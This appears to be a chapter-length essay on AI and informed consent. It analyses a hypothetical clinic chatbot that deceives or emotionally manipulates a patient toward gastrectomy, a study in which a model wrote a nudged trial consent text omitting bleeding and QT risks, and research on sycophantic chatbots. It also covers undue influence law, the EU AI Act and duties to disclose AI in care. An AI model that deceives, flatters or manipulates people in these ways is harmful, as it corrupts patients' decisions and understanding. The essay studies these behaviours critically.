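Faden and Beauchamp held that a person authorises something autonomously only if she is free from control, and they divided influence into three kinds. Coercion is a threat so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the person to resist it, and it always invalidates consent. Persuasion gives her reasons that she can assess for herself, and leaves her free. Manipulation falls between the two, and whether it invalidates consent depends on how hard it is to resist.

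The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes an example of a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward, so the case falls between persuasion and coercion. Because a chatbot can rarely threaten anyone, most of the hard cases involving AI also fall into this middle category, and philosophers disagree about what belongs there.

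### What counts as manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily notice. This definition covers a chatbot with a secret sales target, but not nagging or guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though they are obvious. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the intention to get one.

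Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost everything a chatbot does, because the user reads its messages and thinks about them. If the definition is widened to include any influence that isn't strictly rational, it counts graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Massimo Renzo offers a better version, in which the manipulator uses a person's ability to reason but interferes with it, so that the person responds less well to the reasons she has.

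Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation is either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers both lies and guilt trips but doesn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work, and thinks that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation they have. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples "crippled" the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, and that the most influential alternative, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, also fails.

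### Four versions of Helen's third evening

Suppose the clinic runs Helen's chatbot, and she decides on the operation at the end of the third evening. In the balanced version of the conversation, the chatbot compares surgery with drugs and diets, tells her that the operation is permanent and that reflux could roughen her voice, and says that surgery still looks best for her knees. In the one-sided version, everything it tells her is true, but nearly all of it is about weight loss and knees, and it never mentions reflux. In the false version, it tells her that a surgeon could rebuild her stomach later, which the clinic knows is false. In the emotional version, Helen has mentioned that she is lonely, and the chatbot repeatedly describes her housebound, without pupils or visitors, and says how proud it will be of her if she has the operation.

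| Version | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason, taken literally | Interfering with reasoning (Renzo) | Deception or playing on weakness (Rudinow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No | No |
| True but one-sided | Yes, if she could not easily notice the gap | No | Yes, if the clinic wanted to stop her weighing the risk | Only if the omission counts as deception |
| False claim | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
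| Loneliness or fear | No, if she can see what it is doing | No | Yes, if the feeling goes beyond what the facts justify | Yes |

On all the accounts, Helen's consent is free in the balanced version, even though the chatbot recommends surgery. On the literal bypassing account, it is also free in the false-claim version, because she reasons well from a false premise. That is a good reason to reject the account, though her consent would be defective anyway because she misunderstands something material. The choice of account matters more for the other two versions.

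In the one-sided version, Helen could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. A barrister may argue this way in court because everyone knows the other side will have its turn. No one presents the other side at Helen's kitchen table, and she may think she has heard both. If the clinic left out reflux to keep her from weighing it, Renzo's account seems to give the right answer.

Fear is harder to judge. If Helen's knees are likely to get much worse, some fear is appropriate, and a chatbot that described the prospect vividly might help her take it seriously. The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that manipulators try to give people emotions that don't suit the situation. By that test, the clinic should be able to show that the risk justifies the fear. The chatbot's expressions of pride in Helen fail the test more clearly, because pleasing a chatbot is not a reason to have most of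 her stomach removed. Helen may recognize what the chatbot is doing and still find it hard to resist, so the hidden-influence account seems wrong to rule out manipulation in this version.

For consent, Renzo's account is probably the most useful, because it concerns what happened to the patient's reasoning. But an influence can be manipulative without invalidating consent. If the chatbot only told Helen she was brave, she could ignore it, and on Faden and Beauchamp's view she would still be substantially free. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy, because its target still makes her own choice. Helen does choose in all four versions, but so does a patient whose surgeon lies to her about the operation, and few people would call that patient's consent valid.

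### When nobody meant to manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and an AI system may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which software tries different versions of a web page and keeps whichever produces the most sales. The software might end up using tactics that would plainly be manipulative if a person chose them. Some philosophers would say it manipulates people only in a looser sense, or not at all. Michael Klenk thinks manipulation requires only carelessness about whether an influence shows people genuine reasons. On his account, a clinic that rewarded its chatbot for bookings and never checked how it got them could be manipulating patients, even if nobody told the chatbot to frighten anyone.

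Helen can't think about reflux any better just because the chatbot emphasized her loneliness by accident. But an unplanned influence doesn't always undermine consent. If a week of rain depressed her and made surgery more attractive, we wouldn't say the weather had made her choice unfree. The difference is that someone built the chatbot and could have tested it. Intention matters a great deal when deciding whom to punish, but for consent to be undermined, it seems enough that someone was responsible for the influence and could have prevented it.

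### Nudges in medical consent

A nudge is a subtle, deliberate influence on a choice that leaves every option open. A surgeon, for instance, can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and there is some evidence that more patients agree to it when they hear about survival. Is it manipulative for a surgeon to use the first figure because he thinks they should have the operation?

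Defenders point out that the surgeon has to present the figures somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The surgeon can also give both figures. One still has to come first, but the order probably sways the patient much less than giving only one figure would.

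Researchers who need volunteers for clinical trials have a reason to nudge people into taking part. *A nudge toward participation* (2016) recommends using behavioural economics to improve enrolment. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (2023) argues that influencing potential participants can be ethically acceptable, but that researchers must look for such influences in their recruitment methods and disclose them to the ethics committee. According to the paper, neither researchers nor committees are yet well equipped to do this.

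Language models can now write such nudges on request. *New paper* (2026), an announcement from TU Braunschweig, one of the universities involved, describes *Algorithmic nudging for clinical trial participation*, a case study by Rudra, Balke and colleagues. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a cancer trial in which people would receive a drug for the first time. They asked for a standard text, a strictly neutral one, and one that subtly encouraged people to enrol. They then compared how the texts dealt with voluntariness, risks, benefits and the value of the research.

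The nudged text emphasised close monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two texts disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. TU Braunschweig says this shows how much can change "without changing a single fact", but leaving out a serious risk is a failure of disclosure. An ethics committee could catch it by comparing the text with a list of known risks. The emphasis on reversibility is harder to police and may matter just as much, since people who think they can undo a choice have less reason to check it first.

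The study compared three texts that one model wrote about one trial, so it shows what a model will write when asked to nudge people, but not how many more would enrol as a result. The standard prompt contained no instruction to encourage enrolment, and the resulting text disclosed the risks. Rudra and colleagues want neutrality by default, a ban on prompts designed to recruit, independent scrutiny of how companies tune the models, and a clear account of which interventions are permissible. They also want ethics committees to document prompts and outputs. These records would be especially important if a chatbot gave each volunteer a different explanation, because the committee could not approve a single text in advance.

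A chatbot could also make consent freer. *RESPECT*, a paper on a conversational system for research consent, suggests that such systems might help people who would otherwise be influenced by deference to authority or a wish to seem like a "model" participant. A patient may find it easier to question software than her oncologist. But *Accountability for large language models in health care* warns that a model's confident tone and apparent completeness can strengthen the effect of its framing. The same system might remove the pressure to please a doctor and still steer the patient by the order in which it lists the risks.

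Strict neutrality makes sense when recruiting for a trial, because whoever runs it benefits when people agree, but it would be a poor rule for all medical advice. Helen may reasonably want a recommendation, and in the balanced conversation she got one without being manipulated.

### The trouble with an agreeable adviser

An AI adviser can distort a choice by agreeing with what the person already thinks, even if it promotes nothing. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers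 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set to do one or the other. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

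| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after agreement rather than criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participants' own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to return for advice after receiving them. Believing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less, but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgments. Similarly, labelling AI-written political messages didn't make them less persuasive.

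The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare the effects of agreement and criticism, and part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The experiments also concerned quarrels, which involve another person. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned that person less, which may explain some of the effect. In a conversation about surgery, the missing perspective might be that of patients who regretted the operation, but nobody has tested this.

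In the earlier example, a patient who had the operation without a reliable second opinion lost 3. A patient who is inclined to have it loses just as much if she mistakes the agreement of a chatbot that agrees with whatever she thinks for a second opinion, because she has the operation whether or not it suits her. Participants in the experiments made a similar mistake. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair" when the models had only repeated the participants' own views.

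When a chatbot agrees with a patient's plan to have an operation, it doesn't impose another party's aim on her, as a clinic's sales pitch does. If she had good reasons for the operation, the chatbot's agreement doesn't make her choice involuntary. It mainly harms her understanding, because she believes her plan has been scrutinized when it hasn't been. That harm is harder to excuse if the company knew its training rewarded flattery and did nothing about it.

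### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether similar problems arise in ordinary use of the chatbot Claude. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

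Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But roughly 5% of conversations about health and wellness carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development. The risk of false beliefs came more often from Claude endorsing what the user already thought than from Claude making something up. Users also rated conversations with at least a moderate risk more favourably than average. If companies train models on such ratings, they may be rewarding the behaviour that creates these risks.

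The 5% figure needs caution because a conversation could count as a moderate risk if Claude merely failed to challenge a misperception, and because a Claude model made the ratings. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale many could still have confused mild with moderate. The researchers found signs of actual harm much less often. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. That is probably an underestimate, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

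A few users told Claude that it knew better than they did and asked its permission for everyday and financial decisions. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and people rightly defer to doctors. But conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority, or had become attached to it, were more likely to show signs of actual harm.

### Undue influence and the trusted chatbot

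English law has long protected people who defer to someone they trust. A court can set aside a transaction that someone obtained through undue influence, which means by abusing trust or pressure. A person can prove actual undue influence by showing that someone improperly pressured or dominated her into the transaction. Alternatively, she can raise a presumption of undue influence by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that she acted freely. The law treats some relationships, including those of doctor and patient and of solicitor and client, as relationships of trust without further proof.

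The presumption doesn't depend on bad intentions. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave its head almost everything she owned. The judges didn't think the head had behaved badly, but they accepted that the gifts had been open to challenge. Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue. A court could therefore apply this doctrine to a chatbot without deciding whether software can intend anything.

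*Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974) suggests how reliance on a chatbot might count as a relationship of trust. A bank doesn't normally have such a relationship with its customers. But Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer, had long relied on his bank for advice, and its assistant manager came to his home with a form that put his farmhouse at risk for his son's debts. The Court of Appeal set the agreement aside. A saver who had discussed her finances with an investment firm's chatbot every week for a year could make a similar argument. She might have told it more than Bundy told his bank, and the firm might have encouraged her to rely on it.

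There are serious obstacles, though. Software isn't a legal person, so the saver would have to show that she trusted the firm through its chatbot, and the firm would reply that it had told her in its terms not to treat the conversation as advice. The transaction must also call for an explanation. Giving up a guaranteed pension for the firm's own expensive fund might do so, but paying the normal price for a common operation probably wouldn't. If she relied on an unrelated company's chatbot, a seller who had no reason to suspect undue influence could usually hold her to the bargain. The case is strongest when the seller supplies the chatbot and profits from the trust it builds, but English judges don't seem to have decided whether the doctrine extends that far.

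Doctors have to consider undue influence too. *Re T* (1992) concerned a pregnant woman who refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that her refusal didn't bind the doctors, partly because of her mother's influence. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges, accepted that relatives may persuade a patient, even strongly, as long as she still decides for herself. He told doctors to consider how tired, ill or depressed the patient is and what her relationship is with the person persuading her. If doctors considered the same things when a patient accepts surgery, Helen's loneliness would be relevant, and so would her attachment to a chatbot that had listened to her for three evenings. Her surgeon would also have a reason to ask who had helped her decide.

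Setting a transaction aside works best when someone can give the property back. A court could return a saver's money, and perhaps compensate her for the lost guarantee, but it couldn't restore Helen's stomach. A finding of undue influence is therefore useful to a surgical patient mainly if someone raises the problem before the operation.

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent some manipulation before it causes harm. Article 5(1)(a), which INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. That list resembles several of the philosophical accounts joined by "or". Using such a technique breaks the law only if it also materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they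 wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an official explanation within the Act, describes significant harm as including sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. An unsuitable gastrectomy or the loss of most of a pension would surely qualify, but buying an unwanted novel would not. Irreversible decisions are therefore among the most likely to meet the threshold. How probable the harm must be is less clear. A clinic whose operation suited 95 patients in 100 could argue that harm was unlikely, but one whose operation suited only 60 would find that harder to argue.

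It is also hard to show that people would have decided differently. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored title, but nobody can say which of them would have chosen differently without the persuasion. A regulator could run a similar comparison on a clinic's chatbot, using volunteers who weren't about to have surgery.

The false version of Helen's conversation fits the ban best, because the chatbot deceived her about whether surgeons could reverse the operation. The one-sided version is a doubtful case that would depend on whether the omission made the true statements misleading. The emotional version could count as purposefully manipulative if the clinic designed the chatbot to use patients' fears to persuade them. A separate rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social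 or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. However, the law firm Freshfields notes that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban in some circumstances. A company whose chatbot learned to manipulate users during training could try to rely on this exception. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* make this defence harder, because they call for companies that supply general-purpose chatbots to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

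Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Authorities have been able to enforce the prohibitions since August 2025, but about six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a regulator, but this safeguard is weaker for manipulation, since most people in the book experiment didn't notice the chatbot's bias.

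## Must a professional say that AI shaped a recommendation?

Helen at least knew that she was talking to a chatbot. When AI advises the doctor instead, the patient may never hear of it. Suppose Daniel has a CT scan because of a stubborn cough. The radiologist sees a small nodule in his right lung and thinks it looks harmless. Then she opens the hospital's AI software, which rates the nodule 85% likely to be cancer, and she changes her mind. Daniel's surgeon recommends removing the lobe containing the nodule. He explains the operation and its risks well, and says they could instead wait three months and scan again. He doesn't mention the software. The lobe won't grow back, so if the nodule was harmless, Daniel will have lost part of a lung unnecessarily.

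### What American courts would probably say

Cohen concluded in 2020 that American doctors who don't tell patients they used AI usually don't breach the law of informed consent. Existing case law did not address the question, so he reasoned by comparison. In his simplest comparison, AI is one more input to the doctor's thinking, like a half-remembered lecture, a journal article or the results of her last thirty patients. No court expects her to list those when she recommends an operation, so if AI is a similar input, she need not mention it either. Cohen thought this would probably hold under both the professional and the reasonable-patient standards.

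Patients have had more success in court when someone other than their chosen doctor treated them. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man with kidney stones said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi, who was off duty that day, and two colleagues operated instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the doctors could be liable. An AI system that makes a diagnosis resembles a substitute the patient wasn't told about, and Cohen thinks the comparison is strongest when the system replaces the doctor completely. In 2018, for example, US regulators allowed the sale of software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The comparison is weaker when the doctor only takes the AI's output into account. Patients may also care more about who operates on them than about who or what produced the recommendation.

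Relying on AI can also be compared to a surgeon's inexperience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a surgeon told a patient that he had done dozens of comparable operations, although hers was of a more difficult kind. The operation left her quadriplegic, and Wisconsin's highest court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know how experienced he was. By analogy, a general doctor who can do a specialist's work only with AI might have to tell patients so. But most American courts have refused to make doctors disclose their experience.

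Cohen also considered conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a man's spleen without telling him of plans to develop a cell line from it. California's highest court required doctors to disclose personal interests that may affect their judgment. The comparison with AI works best if a hospital adopted the AI to save money, and is weaker if the hospital's aim was to improve diagnosis, which doesn't compete with the patient's health.

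Cohen suggests that doctors should have to disclose when they lack evidence that an AI is reliable, rather than whenever they can't explain how it reached its answer. Cohen imagines a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Patients would certainly want to know about that. But doctors also prescribed aspirin without understanding how it worked, and nobody thought they had to tell patients so. The difference is that doctors had good evidence that aspirin helped, and there is none for the 8-Ball.

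He thought a patient's claim was most plausible if the doctor lied when asked about AI, if the AI was effectively in charge, if it served some goal other than the patient's health, or if the doctor had no good reason to trust it. Claims about surgery are also stronger, because some states require informed consent only for invasive procedures. Daniel's case is better than most because he is having surgery and the software determined what the radiologist reported.

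He might still lose, because under *Canterbury* he would have to show that a prudent person who knew about the software would have declined the operation. A jury might doubt that the words "we used AI" would have stopped anyone. It would probably care more that the radiologist had thought the nodule harmless until she saw the score.

### What patients want to know

What a reasonable patient would consider significant is partly a question of fact. In 2020, Cohen knew of no study that had measured it for medical AI, but surveys have since come close to doing so. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about any use of AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

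| What the provider uses AI for | Adults who say the provider should tell them |
|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

The first row doesn't settle Daniel's case, because people can want to know something that wouldn't change their decision. In the last row, more than half of adults want to know if AI booked their appointment, which can hardly affect whether they should have an operation. In Briody, Singh and colleagues' *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, 96% of respondents at a single centre wanted to know if AI had interpreted their images, and most wanted to give consent, either in writing (53.4%) or verbally (33.6%). Those are stronger demands, but the survey doesn't show how many respondents would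 have chosen a different treatment.

Cohen suggested a better test, in which researchers describe the same recommendation to everyone, mention the AI to only some of them, and compare how many in each group accept. The nearest result concerns AI scribes, which record a consultation and write the doctor's notes. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Travis Gilly, who cites evidence that consent to these recordings falls from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learn what the tool is, where the audio goes and who has a commercial interest in it. Specific facts can change what people agree to, but this evidence is about consent to a recording and may not apply to a decision like Daniel's about his lung.

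The answers may also change over time. Patients may stop caring about AI once it is routine, but only if they know it is routine, and that depends partly on whether doctors tell them.

### Why patients and doctors report such different numbers

Only 16% of the adults in the Pew survey said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. But *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a press release from the American Medical Association, reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices.

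The AMA's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), gives a lower figure of 72% for doctors who used at least one of 17 listed applications. The AMA reached 81% for "awareness or use" by adding the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The 72% figure is the fairer one to compare with 2023, when use was 38%, and it is not quite double. The AMA's press release says that use has more than doubled, but that counts the unsure doctors, and the 2023 survey had no "unsure" option.

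Most of the remaining gap could come from what the surveys counted. The most common use of AI, reported by 39% of doctors, was summarising medical research and standards of care. A patient whose doctor looks up a guideline this way would have no reason to say that AI played a part in her care. Only 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis. The AMA also counted doctors, while Pew counted patients, so a doctor who uses AI for one patient in twenty counts as a user even though the other nineteen can truthfully say that she didn't use it for them.

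Patients may also encounter AI that their own doctors didn't choose. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Subtracting 16% from 81% therefore doesn't measure how many patients are unaware that AI has affected their care. The 46% who weren't sure are better evidence that doctors and hospitals aren't telling people.

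Patients often don't tell their doctors that they use AI either. Many doctors are probably in the same position as Helen's surgeon, who didn't know about her chatbot. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients disclosed it, and 29% had never had a patient mention it.

The AMA also asked doctors to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability came first, requirements to get patients' consent sixth, and requirements to disclose AI use last. The ranking doesn't show whether doctors think patients have a right to know. But where the law requires doctors to disclose only what their profession customarily discloses, a duty to mention AI will arise only if doctors start mentioning it voluntarily, and they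 don't seem to consider that a priority.

### Proposals for a wider duty

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, agrees with Cohen about the current law. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she says that doctors have no duty to disclose AI in most cases, except when the patient asks or the AI's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. She still sees strong ethical reasons to say more, and proposes "proportionate transparency", under which a doctor must explain more about the AI the more it influences the treatment. Daniel's doctors would have to explain much more than a doctor who used AI to tidy her notes. But a doctor may not know how much the AI influenced her. Most shoppers in the book experiment didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them, and a radiologist may honestly believe that she would have reached the same conclusion without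 the score.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a threshold for disclosure instead. Under its Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, patients must be told about the AI's role once it stops being a background tool and becomes a meaningful participant in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The rule doesn't require anyone to explain how the AI works, let the patient veto its use, or offer care without it.

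Rodriguez argues that *Canterbury* already supports a duty to disclose AI's role, because a reasonable patient would care that something other than a human made the judgment. Courts have treated the substitution of another surgeon, the involvement of trainees, and the reading of a scan by someone outside the hospital as important to patients' autonomy. Cohen had doubts about extending the surgical cases to recommendations, but the outsourced reading of a scan is closer to Daniel's case.

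"Meaningful participant" is still vague. Software that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans could affect a diagnosis by delaying it, even though it doesn't interpret them. Rodriguez defends the rule because it lets patients know who or what exercised authority over their care, which is reasonable to want, but it gives them little help with their decisions. Daniel could hear that AI took part in his diagnosis and have no idea whether to be reassured or alarmed.

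*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, by the Stanford researchers Mello, Char and Xu (2025), starts from what patients can do with the information. According to *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, the paper proposes that a hospital ask how likely an AI tool is to cause physical harm and how much patients could do if they knew about it. The hospital seeks consent if both are high, notifies patients if only one is, and does neither if both are low. Patients can act by opting out of the tool or changing their own behaviour. For example, a woman who knows that AI wrote the nursing summary about her mother may check it for mistakes and alert the next nurse.

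### Who is supposed to catch the mistakes?

The commentary objects that this makes patients and their families responsible for quality control. The daughter would need to find the summary, know what it should contain and recognise an error. Yet Mello, Char and Xu also oppose telling patients about every tool, partly because people in hospital already have too much information to absorb. Patients too overwhelmed to hear about AI seem unlikely to be alert enough to check its output.

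The proposal also relies on doctors to catch errors, since hospitals are supposed to consider only the risk that remains after a human has reviewed the AI's output. Mello, Char and Xu concede that reviewers may be too busy, or too ready to trust the software. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions pulled them towards the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were. A hospital that lacks the staff to test its software also has an incentive to rate the risk as low, because it then doesn't have to do anything. In a 2025 survey that the commentary cites, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident they could identify emerging AI risks.

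The commentary argues that competent intermediaries should evaluate AI for patients, but acknowledges that these don't yet exist in healthcare. They would be better than an anxious relative at finding software errors, but they would not make disclosure pointless. Even if Daniel can't interpret his own scan, knowing about the AI lets him ask another radiologist to do it. The objection is strongest when a hospital tells patients about AI instead of testing it, or assumes that patients who were told have accepted the risk of its mistakes.

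Disclosure may also harm patients by putting them off good advice. The commentary accepts this and cites evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own but rated them significantly lower once they knew AI was involved. Declining public openness to AI may be making this worse. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a poll in which 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. If the software is right about Daniel's nodule and he refuses surgery because he dislikes AI, he could die as a result of being told.

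That is a reason to tell him how accurate the software is as well, but a poor reason to say nothing. Under *Canterbury*, doctors could not withhold a material risk for fear that the patient would refuse treatment. A better argument for restraint, from Cohen, is that every extra disclosure competes for the patient's attention. He imagines a form stating that the doctor consulted "a large number of inputs", including machine learning. Such a sentence would protect the hospital, but patients would learn nothing from it.

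Accuracy can also depend on who the patient is. Cohen describes a hypothetical system for breast cancer care that performs worse for Black women because its developers trained it on too few mammograms from Black women. It might still be better than no system, and he suggests that doctors could then tell Black women that it works less well for them. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, goes further, arguing that doctors should disclose any reliance on AI that is likely to encode inequities. Both proposals require the doctor to know how the system performs for different groups, and usually only its developer can tell her.

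### What state laws require

The United States has no national rule requiring providers to disclose every use of AI in a patient's care, so the answer depends on the state.

Texas has the broadest duty. Its statute, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires providers to disclose AI that they use "in relation to health care service or treatment". *The Informed Consent Frontier*, a guide from Censinet, which sells risk-management services, says the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous. Providers don't need the patient's consent to use the AI. According to Gilly, Texas has expressly approved a standard line about AI on its public hospitals' forms.

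California's AB 3030 also requires notice but not consent, and it covers much less. It applies when clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to communicate with patients. Fox News reports that these messages must include a clear disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human professional. Neither is required if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message before it goes out. This exception makes sense if the reviewer reads carefully, but it relies on the same human check that failed in the mammogram study.

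In autumn 2026, California enacted further health AI laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a law firm's summary, describes two that cover AI systems that aid diagnosis or treatment. SB 503 requires developers and healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects. Developers must also give providers information about the training data, the system's limitations and how to monitor it. AB 1979 requires providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent professional judgment when they use such a system. None of these duties requires anyone to notify patients or get their consent. But SB 503 could give doctors the facts they need for a useful disclosure, such as whether the system works less well for some patients.

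Illinois does require consent, but only in therapy, where it began regulating AI in August 2025. A therapist must disclose the specific AI tool and its purpose. A general intake form that mentions AI among unrelated matters doesn't count as consent, though a line on a form is enough in Texas. The Illinois statute exempts physicians, so a psychiatrist doesn't have to follow it, but an advanced practice psychiatric nurse doing similar work does. Gilly argues that the exemption was deliberate, because the legislature wrote a clear standard and then chose whom to excuse.

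### When consent to AI is already compulsory

A legal duty to obtain consent wouldn't guarantee that patients heard anything useful about the AI. Clinical trials show this, because researchers normally have to obtain consent and the AI is often what they are testing. *Decoding Informed Consent* (Ramos, 2026) describes a study in which Hankun Su and colleagues examined the consent documents for 114 trials involving AI. In 58% of them, the researchers did not disclose the type of AI or its intended role. Benefits were mentioned in 88.6% of the documents, but 18.4% mentioned no risks.

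Only 14% of the documents were both reasonably short (under 15,000 characters, or very roughly 2,500 words) and reasonably readable. Documents for riskier trials were no easier to understand than the rest. Almost 45% had no clear policy on what would happen to participants' data if they withdrew, and only 3.5% let participants choose. Withdrawal may therefore be less complete than participants expect.

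Su and colleagues propose a checklist of minimum requirements. Researchers would state what kind of AI they are using, what it does and how much it decides by itself, and present its risks as prominently as its benefits. They would also update participants if the AI changed during the trial. Most of this would suit ordinary care too, except perhaps the type of AI. Daniel would want to know how much the system decided, but he probably wouldn't care whether it used "deep learning".

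### Daniel's operation under each rule

The table assumes that Daniel's operation takes place in the state concerned and that he hasn't asked about AI.

| Rule | Must he be told about the software? | Must he consent to its use? |
|---|---|---|
| US case law, as Cohen reads it | Probably not, though its decisive role helps his case | No |
| Gerke's proportionate transparency | Yes, in some detail | Not necessarily |
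| Rodriguez's rule | Yes, that it took part in the diagnosis | No |
| Mello, Char and Xu's proposal | Depends on how the hospital rates it | Only if both ratings are high |
| Texas | Yes, but a general notice may be enough | No |
| California, AB 3030 | No, unless generative AI writes to him and no clinician reviews the message | No |
| California, laws from January 2027 | Not under the duties described above | No |
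| Illinois therapy statute | No, since this is surgery by a physician | No |

The Stanford proposal could produce any of its three answers. Losing part of a lung unnecessarily is a serious harm, but a hospital that trusts its radiologists to correct the software would rate the remaining risk as low. If it can also arrange for someone to read the scan without the software, Daniel can act on the information, and the hospital should notify him. If it can't, it might decide to tell him nothing. A hospital that admitted its radiologists often defer to the software would have to disclose more, notifying Daniel even if it couldn't offer the other reading and seeking his consent if it could.

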